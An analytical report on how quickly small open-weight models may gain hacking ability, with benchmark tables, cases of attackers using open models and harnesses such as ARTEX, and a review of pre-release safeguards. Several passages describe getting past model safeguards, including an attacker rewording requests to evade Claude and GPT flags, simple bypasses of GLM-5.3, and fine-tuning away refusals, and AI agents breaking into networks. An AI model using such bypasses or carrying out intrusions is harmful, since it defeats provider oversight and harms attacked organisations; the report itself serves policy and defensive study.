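One way to make a small model more capable is distillation, in which a developer trains it (the student) on the output of a stronger model (the teacher). The student can simply learn from text the teacher has written, as Nie and colleagues' flaw-finding model did. In a fuller form, the student also learns how likely the teacher thought each possible next word was. Training then reduces a measure of disagreement between them,

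D = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) / q(w)),

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers all possible words. Suppose the teacher gives three words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. D is then about 0.18, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. A single example teaches the student more this way than the chosen word alone would.

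Distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at writing exploits than its general scores suggested. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would pick up little of Claude's hacking skill. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking by letting it practise in controlled environments, which suggests that filtering the teacher's answers doesn't delay other developers for long.

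Filters do not stop a developer from distilling a large open model into a small one, because the developer can run the large model privately, without filters, and see its full probabilities. A closed model's protections may therefore slow the spread of hacking ability to large open models but not from those to small ones.

Small models also improve because developers find more efficient designs and training methods and use better data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, which imply that the computation needed for a given ability halves every 6 to 8 months. One estimate comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), which found that the price of a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, of which better algorithms accounted for about a factor of 3.

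It is tempting to convert this into a date for small models, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model of 700 billion parameters. To fit Epoch AI's limit of 40 billion, a model of the same ability would have to be 17.5 times smaller. If the required number of parameters fell by a factor of 3 each year, that would take

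ln(17.5) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 2.6 years.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, lists GLM-5.3 at 320 billion parameters instead, which would cut the estimate to 1.9 years. Both estimates are much longer than the 3 to 9 months from Epoch AI's tests. Part of the reason may be that computation and memory don't shrink together. A compact model with as many active parameters as a large one may need far fewer in total. Another reason may be that small models master exam questions more easily than long, varied tasks.

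Later training can also make a model much more capable without changing its size. According to Z.ai, all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, came from further training on the same base. Small models have improved between generations in the same way, as successive Qwen models did in Air and colleagues' tests.

#### The little evidence that concerns hacking

CAISI's tests of models from 2025 provide a rare comparison because they include OpenAI's gpt-oss. Even its larger version fits on a single data-centre card. CAISI reported these results on CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in web applications, and Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag problems.

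| Model | Type | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | closed | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | large open | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| gpt-oss | small | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | large open | 36.7 | 40.0 |

The small model beat DeepSeek V3.1, a far larger model from the same month, on both tests. On these short tasks in 2025, the delay between large and small open models was close to zero. One reason may be that OpenAI, a developer of frontier models, built gpt-oss itself. Such a company can apply its methods directly to a small open model without waiting for anyone to build a large one.

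Results on long tasks are less alarming. Air and colleagues' self-replication test is the most useful of the 2026 tests because it included both a small model, Qwen3.6-27B, and Opus 4.6. Opus succeeded more than twice as often. AISI runs each new large model through the same ranges and records which older closed model it matches, but nobody seems to have done this for small models. Until someone does, any figure for how far small models trail at hacking is partly a guess.

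### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.6

The following example adds the two delays to show how long a model that runs on a gaming card with 32 GB of memory might take to reach the ability of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. It illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast.

On short hacking tasks, the large open model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in June 2026, four months after Opus 4.6 was released. Small open models would take another 3 to 9 months to catch up, based on Epoch AI's figures. The total is then 7 to 13 months, which falls between September 2026 and March 2027. For long attacks, AISI's range suggests that a large open model takes about seven months to catch up, which raises the total to 10 to 16 months. Using Osman's figure of 18 months instead of the 3 to 9 months gives a total of 22 months for short tasks.

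| Assumptions | Closed to large open | Large open to gaming card | Date for Opus 4.6's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks, Epoch AI's figures | 4 months | 3–9 months | September 2026 to March 2027 |
| Long attacks, Epoch AI's figures | 7 months | 3–9 months | December 2026 to June 2027 |
| Short tasks, Osman's forecast | 4 months | 18 months | December 2027 |

The dates span more than a year, mostly because the estimated delay between large and small open models varies. Hacking skill may be harder to fit into a small model than exam knowledge, because knowledge of many obscure systems takes up parameters and small models have made more mistakes in long tasks. If so, the earlier dates are too early. However, a harness that looks up missing facts, as the Toronto worm did for flaws its model had never seen, would make the dates earlier.

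Adding the delays also assumes that the ability reaches a large open model before a small one. A frontier developer could skip that stage, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and the estimated date would then be too late. If the companies behind GLM and Kimi stopped publishing weights, developers of small models would lose their most convenient teacher models, and the delay could become much longer.

Finally, the date depends on which single GPU the model has to fit on. An 80 GB data-centre card has 2.5 times the memory of an RTX 5090, so a model with Opus 4.6's ability should fit on the data-centre card sooner.

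## What have attackers done with open models so far?

By December 2026 there was good public evidence that attackers use open-weight models, but very little that they use small ones. The clearest case with a small model is Russian malware from 2025, but the model ran on a hosting company's servers rather than the attackers' own computers.

News reports about these attacks are easy to misread because "open-source" often refers to the harness, which attackers can use with a closed model. Attackers can also rent access to an open-weight model, but then they lose the privacy of running it themselves. Reports are most useful when they state which model the attackers used, how big it was and where it ran, but few do.

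### Confirmed malware and intrusions

In June 2025, Google identified malware that queried a language model for instructions during live operations against Ukraine. APT28, a hacking group linked to Russia, used the malware, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL and Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, calls LameHug. Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, identifies the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and says this was the first malware observed querying a language model in real use. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the model generated commands that collected files and system data for the attackers to steal.

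At 4 bits per parameter, that model takes about 16 GB and fits on a good consumer graphics card. But the malware sent its requests to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and could have noticed and blocked them. The model probably added little. A competent programmer could have written such commands in advance, although commands that vary may be harder for antivirus software to recognise.

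The cases from 2026 are more serious. Between late September and early October, seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches. The security company CrowdStrike found the attackers' infrastructure and reported in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) that they had stolen data. ARTEX is an open-source harness that was published in July 2026 for authorised security testing and works with whichever model its user chooses. Vehent reports that these attackers mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, with the large open model GLM-5.3 and the commercial model Grok 4.6 in supporting roles. Vehent describes the models as mid-tier but doesn't give the DeepSeek model's size. A "flash" model is light compared with the rest of its developer's range, but isn't necessarily small.

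Later in October, CrowdStrike described a larger campaign in which a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside the networks of nine, less than 5% of the targets, though there may have been other break-ins it couldn't confirm (The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026)). The victims included the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the main press account of it cites confirmation from a government or a victim. The evidence is therefore weaker than in South Korea, where the institutions disclosed the breaches themselves.

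A person directed the Vapor Panda campaign, but the agents did a lot of the work. Trent (2026), in *ARTEX at Scale*, says they ran mainly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify, and that planning a single intrusion took about 1.4 billion input tokens. At the prices per 100 million tokens that AISI calculated for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus, the planning would have cost

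14 × $1.19 ≈ $17 with DeepSeek, and 14 × $85 ≈ $1,200 with Claude.

The group's actual cost depends on which DeepSeek model it used and how it paid, but the comparison suggests why an attacker with 200 targets might prefer a cheap open model to a better closed one.

The most direct evidence that attackers run open models privately comes from Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September. Google found that a China-linked group had installed open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) explains that this gives the attackers free computing power and reduces outside monitoring. The case also shows that one assumption behind the Toronto worm, that an attacker can run a model on a victim's hardware, is realistic at least in the cloud.

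| Case | Open model | Size | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | small, consumer card | Hugging Face's servers |
| Breached clouds, reported September 2026 | not named | not given | victims' cloud systems |
| South Korean finance, autumn 2026 | DeepSeek v4.1-flash, GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 large, DeepSeek not given | not given |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | DeepSeek | not given | not given |

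Other cases provide less evidence about open models. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that a Chinese-speaking attacker had used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia. Microsoft found in October that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX to try to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, sometimes gaining privileged access in under three hours. The press accounts of that attack don't name a model. Google also found the first zero-day exploit that it believes a criminal developed with AI, and may have prevented a mass attack by finding it in time. Digital Watch's report on that exploit, *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*, doesn't name a model either.

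### What the official warnings attribute to open models

Of the official warnings, the NCSC's statement of 24 November 2026 comes closest to blaming open models. The agency said that AI-assisted attacks had shown "a marked rise" since September. Martin reports that it attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to hacking harnesses "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the connection through which software uses a hosted model.) The agency didn't estimate how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers, whose customers may well have been using closed models. It also didn't distinguish large open models from small ones.

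*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use. The NCSC found the activity noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that future harnesses might be stealthier. It also said ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

Three weeks earlier, the same agency had sounded less certain. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials pointed to a surge in the flaws software makers were finding and fixing, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The two statements can both be true. AI-assisted attacks may have risen from a low base, or replaced attacks that the same people would otherwise have made by hand, without total exploitation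 rising as fast as the number of newly found flaws. The NCSC's next warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), was about progress in frontier models.

The FBI's warning of 5 December says even less about open models. It says that since at least October, attackers "have conducted SI-enabled campaigns targeting organizations globally", where "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term a presidential order requires in place of AI. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the bureau didn't identify the attackers or the agencies they had targeted. Much of the warning concerns ARTEX, a harness that The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) correctly describes as open-source. That description doesn't cover the weights of the model behind the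 harness.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) went a little further that week, saying it had responded to "numerous" incidents with such harnesses at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure organisations. It gave no count and did not distinguish attempted break-ins from successful ones. CISA and the NCSC agree on the main point, that attackers are using the same techniques against the same kinds of flaws as before, but faster and against more targets at once.

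Removing ARTEX's code after publication did not stop the tool from spreading. The code was removed from GitHub, the main site for sharing software, on 8 October. A count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the public internet between June and late November, and 7,596 of them (90%) first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and authorised testers. There is little reason to expect that withdrawing a small model's weights would work better.

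### Forum talk and a prototype mistaken for an attack

Criminals do discuss open models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that users of Russian-language forums were soon sharing ways around the safeguards of GLM-5.2. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint, who described these discussions, also said that much of the AI-generated malware researchers had found in use wasn't very good, and that criminals' skill with AI did not yet match their ambitions. He said this in June, before ARTEX existed, so his judgement may be out of date.

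Advertisements on these forums do not reliably show which models criminals use. Google found that Xanthorox, a service sold to criminals as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards its sellers had bypassed. Counting such products by their descriptions would overestimate the number of private criminal models and miss some misuse of closed models.

PromptLock is the best-known false alarm. In 2025 the security company ESET found this ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment, and took it for an active threat. It used gpt-oss-20b and was a prototype built by researchers at New York University, as NYU Tandon explains in *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. PromptLock would otherwise be the ideal example of the danger from small models, because gpt-oss-20b runs on a consumer graphics card with no provider monitoring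 its use. The prototype shows that researchers could build such ransomware, but it had no victims.

SiliconANGLE's report on Google's findings from November 2025 still lists PromptLock, a laboratory prototype, among the malware families that Google had identified, alongside LameHug and a program that used Google's closed Gemini model. The report mentions that many of the examples were experimental. A count of "AI malware" taken from that list would therefore include both a prototype and a program that did not use an open-weight model.

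### Why the public record is lopsided

Most of what the public knows about AI-assisted hacking comes from AI companies that caught customers misusing their models. Vehent lists the main cases. Microsoft and OpenAI closed the accounts of five state-linked groups in February 2024, OpenAI had disrupted more than forty malicious networks by October 2025, and Anthropic shut down a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. In each case the company could see the requests. When attackers run a model on their own machines, no company has a record of the requests or an account to close.

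The law firm Mishcon de Reya draws the same conclusion from Anthropic's data on a year of misuse. The data covers only Anthropic's own models, and more sophisticated attackers may choose open ones to avoid detection, so it probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 attacks use closed models and another 100 use privately run open models, and investigators identify the model in 30% of the first group but only 3% of the second. The public record would then contain 30 closed-model cases and 3 open-model cases, so closed models would make up about 91% of the known cases despite being used in half of the attacks. Nobody knows the real identification rates, so the record can't be corrected for this effect.

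A victim's logs may show what an intruder did, and perhaps that it was too fast for a human, but they rarely show which model the intruder used, because a command looks the same whichever model wrote it. In the South Korean and Vapor Panda cases, investigators learned about the models because they recovered configuration files or transcripts from the attackers' servers. Vapor Panda's controller had intermittently exposed this material. Cases discovered this way come disproportionately from careless attackers.

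Even the provider of a closed model doesn't always notice misuse. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes an attacker who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. Researchers got a copy of his files from a machine he had been working on. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past these by rewording his requests.

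Uren argues that the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. That may be right for some of the work, since models of that family took control of practice servers in Palisade's tests. But the attacker gave Claude only vague instructions and relied on it to fill in the rest, and small models have been weakest at long, loosely specified tasks like that. Nobody has repeated his attacks with a small model on a test network.

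Vehent's own conclusion that open weights eliminate the provider's role entirely also goes further than his main example supports. The accounts of the South Korean attacks don't show whether the attacker downloaded DeepSeek's weights or paid for its hosted service. Trent's reference to a "second" commercial model suggests that Vapor Panda may have been a paying customer. If so, a provider had records, though a Chinese company might be unwilling to share them with American investigators.

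For these reasons, the absence of recorded attacks with small models is weak evidence that there have been none. It is still some evidence, because if criminals routinely ran whole campaigns from gaming computers, investigators who seize or come across attackers' machines should eventually find the models on them. The models named so far in the serious cases of 2026 include a large open one and a commercial one, which may only mean that attackers with money prefer more capable models while they can get them.

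### Have the predictions of severe harm failed?

In early October 2026, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the lack of visible disaster was evidence against the people who had warned about open weights. He said prominent commentators had treated Claude Mythos Preview as a weapon that would cause havoc in the wrong hands when Anthropic announced it in April. By his account, GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had since reached about the same level, and more than a month after the release of its weights there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the warnings were a testable prediction and that it was on course to fail. He also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have led to more attacks, but by accelerating existing trends,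 without a sudden jump in risk.

A wave of critical vulnerabilities was then disclosed, including some in GitLab, a widely used software development platform, and one known as PHP2Shell. People began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026) revisited his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on 30 October. He largely stood by it, but wrote that he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry deals with software, and that he should have given more credit to people in the AI safety community who had soberly predicted a period of instability.

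Some of Lambert's critics replied that the AI safety community never predicted a true disaster. Lambert answered that what matters is how people hear such warnings, and gave three examples from April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic wrote that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Lambert considers more reasonable, predicted chaos if attackers got Mythos, because they could use it to find unknown flaws in nearly all software.

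Wiblin's words do answer the critics. But none of the three quotations includes a date or a threshold for harm, so it's hard to see how a September with few attacks could have refuted them. They also concern a different situation. In April, hardly anyone had patched the flaws that Mythos could find. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, selected defenders had been using Mythos for almost five months. If little happened in September, that might be because the head start worked, which would be an argument for delaying the release of such models rather than releasing them in April.

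A month is also a short time to wait for evidence of attacks. Spies try to stay hidden, companies often take weeks to announce a breach, and the public may never learn which model an attacker used. Lambert's test relied on public evidence, which private use of an open model does not produce.

The October disclosures show that people were finding many more serious flaws, but defenders report flaws too, so the disclosures don't prove his opponents right either. On 23 October, CrowdStrike judged that practical obstacles would probably prevent immediate widespread use of PHP2Shell. Lambert makes a similar point about the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3. The exploit could take files from a user's computer as soon as the user visited a website, but an attacker would still need to get people to visit that site. This is a smaller obstacle than he implies, because criminals already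 control many ordinary websites. In June, Uren reported that Dutch police had just removed malware from 14,971 of them in a single operation.

The official statements of November and December are better evidence than the quiet September or the noisy October, and they support Lambert's view of the kind of change under way. British and American agencies both described familiar attacks happening faster, which is close to what he meant by an acceleration. The statements are less helpful for judging the size of the change, because none of the NCSC, CISA and the FBI has published a count. Faster versions of familiar attacks can still do severe harm if they reach enough victims.

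## Can developers reduce the danger before releasing weights?

Filters and account checks stop working once people run a model on their own machines, so a lasting safeguard has to be in the weights. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, leave dangerous material out of its training data, or try to make these protections hard to undo. It can also delay the release to allow time for testing and repairs. None of these measures has yet kept a strong open model from helping with hacking, although leaving material out of the training data has had a measurable effect.

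### Teaching a model to refuse

Refusal training usually comes near the end of development. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it also refuses similar requests it hasn't seen. This is difficult to do for hacking because a criminal and a professional security tester may ask for exactly the same thing.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show that whether the model refuses depends heavily on how a request is worded. CAISI wrote 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. It still refused most when the testers added a jailbreak (wording meant to get around refusals), chosen as the most effective of 30 public ones. But when CAISI set it ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 never refused, in conversations of up to 300 turns. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused 26% of the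 time would still have about a 5% chance of refusing none (0.74<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.05), but even a 26% refusal rate would be a poor safeguard.

The safety nonprofit SaferAI found a sharp contrast with a closed model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in hacking and sensitive biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. Other testers have reported similar weaknesses in large open models:

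| Tester | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 30 openly malicious requests | refused most |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 10 exploit-writing tasks | refused 0% |
| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | hacking and biology tasks | refused 0% |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | exploit writing and a simulated company network | safeguards did not stop it, no rate given |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | 13 attack scenarios | refused 0% |
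| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | simple ways of getting around its safeguards | succeeded 64–100% of the time |

The last figure comes from a competitor, Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues at the company also report that the same methods failed against its safeguarded Claude models, a result that favors Anthropic. But the independent testers' results broadly support the figure, and even the low end of the range offers little protection. If each attempt independently had a 64% chance of success, an attacker who tried three times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.36<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.95).

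The contrast with Claude is weaker evidence about refusal training than it seems. When CAISI tested the safeguards of American models, it left their developers' separate filters on, and Anthropic's "safeguarded" models presumably had such filters too. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, users could run the model without those filters. Closed models also have weaknesses, but their developers can still fix them after release. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

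Better refusal training would help only until someone trained the model to stop refusing. Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards disabled this way. Attackers seldom need to do this for hacking, since the original models mostly comply with hacking requests.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by using software to find and discard dangerous documents before pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from trillions of words of text. They do this before pretraining because models get most of their knowledge from that stage, and the knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

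The best results so far are in biology. Casper and colleagues describe work by O'Brien and colleagues, who greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats by filtering the training data. The models resisted relearning the subject through thousands of further training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

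A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when someone gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answers. One version of filtering also had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues say developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them precisely.

The best evidence on hacking comes from Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model became steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as the company extended its later training. Moonshot AI traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept the general programming tasks.

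The company then compared that version with one trained without the cuts. The models had to turn recently disclosed flaws, in software such as the Linux kernel, into exploits that could run an attacker's code. They received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

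| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). Headlines such as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) are easy to misread because the reduction is relative to a version that Moonshot never published. The new model is still much stronger than Kimi K3, which people already had.

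An attacker could probably make up most of the difference by trying again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model's score would imply a 42.5% chance per attempt. A fourth attempt would then raise its score from 81% to

1 − 0.575<sup>4</sup> ≈ 89%,

almost what the unfiltered version managed in three. In reality some tasks are much harder than others, so the extra attempt would help less than this.

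Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the benchmark and the unfiltered version are private. Still, a company that wanted only good publicity would probably not have published such a modest effect. Moonshot AI says it aimed to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with an open model, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That limit rises as closed developers release stronger models.

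### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

Detailed knowledge of dangerous biological viruses is specialised, so a model can lack it and still be useful for most work. Hacking skills overlap far more with ordinary programming skills. A model that can follow unfamiliar code, work out why a program crashes and repair a memory error already has many of the skills needed to find and exploit that kind of error.

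Moonshot's figures fit this explanation, since the released model improved from 33.3% to 81% even though the company had removed security material from its later training. But K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, so it had already learned from whatever security material was in the older model's training. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a developer filtered the data from the start.

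Even ordinary code can help a model find flaws. The company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec reports that in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Knowing the sound version of a program makes a planted error easier to notice, though it would help less with a real flaw that was always there. No filter could remove this knowledge without removing the popular software that a coding model needs to learn from.

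A harness can also replace some of the knowledge that a filter removes. The Toronto worm's model knew as little about the three newest flaws as if a perfect filter had removed every mention of them from its training data, yet it could exploit them using published information. But the model did have general knowledge of security, which a thorough filter might also have weakened.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work best when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow topics. For hacking, that field would include much of computer security and low-level programming. A model that lacked this knowledge would be worse at writing safe software, and few developers would want to sell it. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

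### Making protections harder to undo

Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a protection in place when someone later modifies the model. The protection is often unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose specific knowledge. Some researchers imitate an attacker during training to make the unlearning last. They repeatedly fine-tune the model towards the harmful behaviour, then adjust the weights so that the same fine-tuning has less effect next time.

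Papers that introduce new defences report better results than independent tests do. According to Casper and colleagues, these papers often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams attack the same defences, the best last for several hundred training steps and most fail within dozens. The units may explain part of the difference, because a step usually uses several examples. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps would be 9,600 examples.

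Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of training steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though it isn't clear how hard it would be to collect suitable training examples. Small models take even less time and money to attack, because each step needs less computation and can run on cheaper hardware.

Defences also tend to be narrow, because developers usually train a model against one kind of modification and another kind may still work. The models that resist modification longest often lose general knowledge and fluency, which gives honest users a reason to choose another model. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents might accidentally remove some protection.

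Tamper resistance currently has little to preserve in the case of hacking, because the models rarely refuse hacking requests. It might be more useful combined with filtering, by making it harder to teach a model what its developer left out of the training data. But an attacker who can put the missing information in the harness doesn't need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that some unlearning methods stopped a model from using dangerous documents it was given, but further training undid the effect.

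Developers also rarely publish tests of how their models behave after tampering. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release.

### Publishing in stages

A developer can first offer a model through its own servers and publish the weights later. Until then it can watch how people use the model, correct mistakes or cancel the release.

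Z.ai took this approach with GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, Axios reports. Z.ai also planned to open the model's most sensitive functions to users whose identity it had verified, according to KrASIA. The company launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, so defenders could start work too (traeai).

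Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. By contrast, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to stay registered while using the companies' most capable hacking models.

The two-week delay doesn't seem to have produced effective safeguards. Irregular tested the officially released version, which refused none of the 13 attack scenarios. The controls may have been even weaker before the delay, but it's impossible to tell without a test of the earlier version. The delay also didn't stop attackers from using the model for long, since those who broke into South Korean financial institutions that autumn used GLM-5.3 in a supporting role.

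A delay can also give defenders time to fix flaws, but two weeks is short. Going by Verizon's figures, organisations typically take about three times as long to fix even known flaws, and defenders have to find new ones first. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave its partners almost five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Fasano and colleagues say the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Users still have to install the patches, but a head start of months helps defenders more than one of two weeks.

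If a developer offers a model through its own service before publishing the weights, outsiders can test the model while the developer can still change its plans. Moonshot released Kimi K3 that way on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published an assessment in which K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting exploits or attacks. Moonshot published the weights anyway. The public got an early warning, but the findings could have prevented the release only if Moonshot had been willing to act on them.

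Researchers have also proposed partial releases, in which the developer keeps some of the model's layers on a server, ties the model to approved hardware, or encrypts it so that it works only with the developer's help. Casper and colleagues regard hardware locks and encryption as useful in niche cases at best. Current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and Qwen3.6-27B is hundreds of times larger. All these methods would also take away some of the independence that leads people to choose a small model.

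### What a small developer could afford

Almost any developer can afford refusal training, and may be able to afford filtering too. If a company spent $1 million on computing to train a small model from scratch, a filter as efficient as O'Brien's would add less than $10,000. A failed filter would cost more, because the developer may discover only at the end of training that it missed too much, and then have to start again.

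Many small developers, however, fine-tune weights published by a company such as Alibaba or Google instead of training from scratch, so they can't filter what the original model learned. They can leave hacking exercises out of their own training, but Moonshot's result suggests this would have a limited effect. The companies that publish the original weights therefore have much more influence over what small models can do.

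Tamper resistance requires more expertise, and testing it properly means trying many kinds of modification. Briefly delaying the release of weights takes little computing, but it does little good unless the developer can host the model, check who is using it and find qualified people to test it. A small company may struggle to find such testers, since the government institutes have concentrated on the strongest models.

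The safeguard tests in the table all used large open models, so they don't show how often small ones refuse. Among small models, gpt-oss-120b never refused OpenAI's hacking tasks. There is better evidence for filtering on small models, because O'Brien and colleagues used models with 6.9 billion parameters, which fit on a consumer card, but their result concerns knowledge of biology. A developer could test whether filtering also limits hacking by repeating Moonshot's comparison on a model of that size, filtering the data from the start and giving both versions a harness that can look things up.

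## How much do open models help defenders?

Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. They have to find a system's flaws, show that the flaws are real, and read the code that intruders leave behind. A model that refuses to do this work can't help them with it, so the weak refusals of open models benefit defenders as well as attackers.

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that openness gives defenders a structural advantage. An organisation can run an open model inside its own network, without sending its source code to an outside company. Its security staff can inspect the system around the model, fine-tune the model on their own data and decide which actions an agent may take without approval. Open weights also let smaller organisations use abilities that a few rich companies would otherwise keep to themselves. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it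 has a commercial interest in this view.

Some research is possible only with a model's weights, such as testing how easily someone can remove its safeguards or building a specialised security model. Makers of specialised security models usually start from weights that another company has published.

### The Hugging Face breach

Three months after making this case, Hugging Face needed an open model for its own defence. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of its production systems, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the attack through AI-assisted monitoring. Staff then wanted to use a model to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

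The company's staff first tried to analyze the attack log with frontier models through commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers. By their account, the model did in hours what would usually take days, and no stolen credentials left the company.

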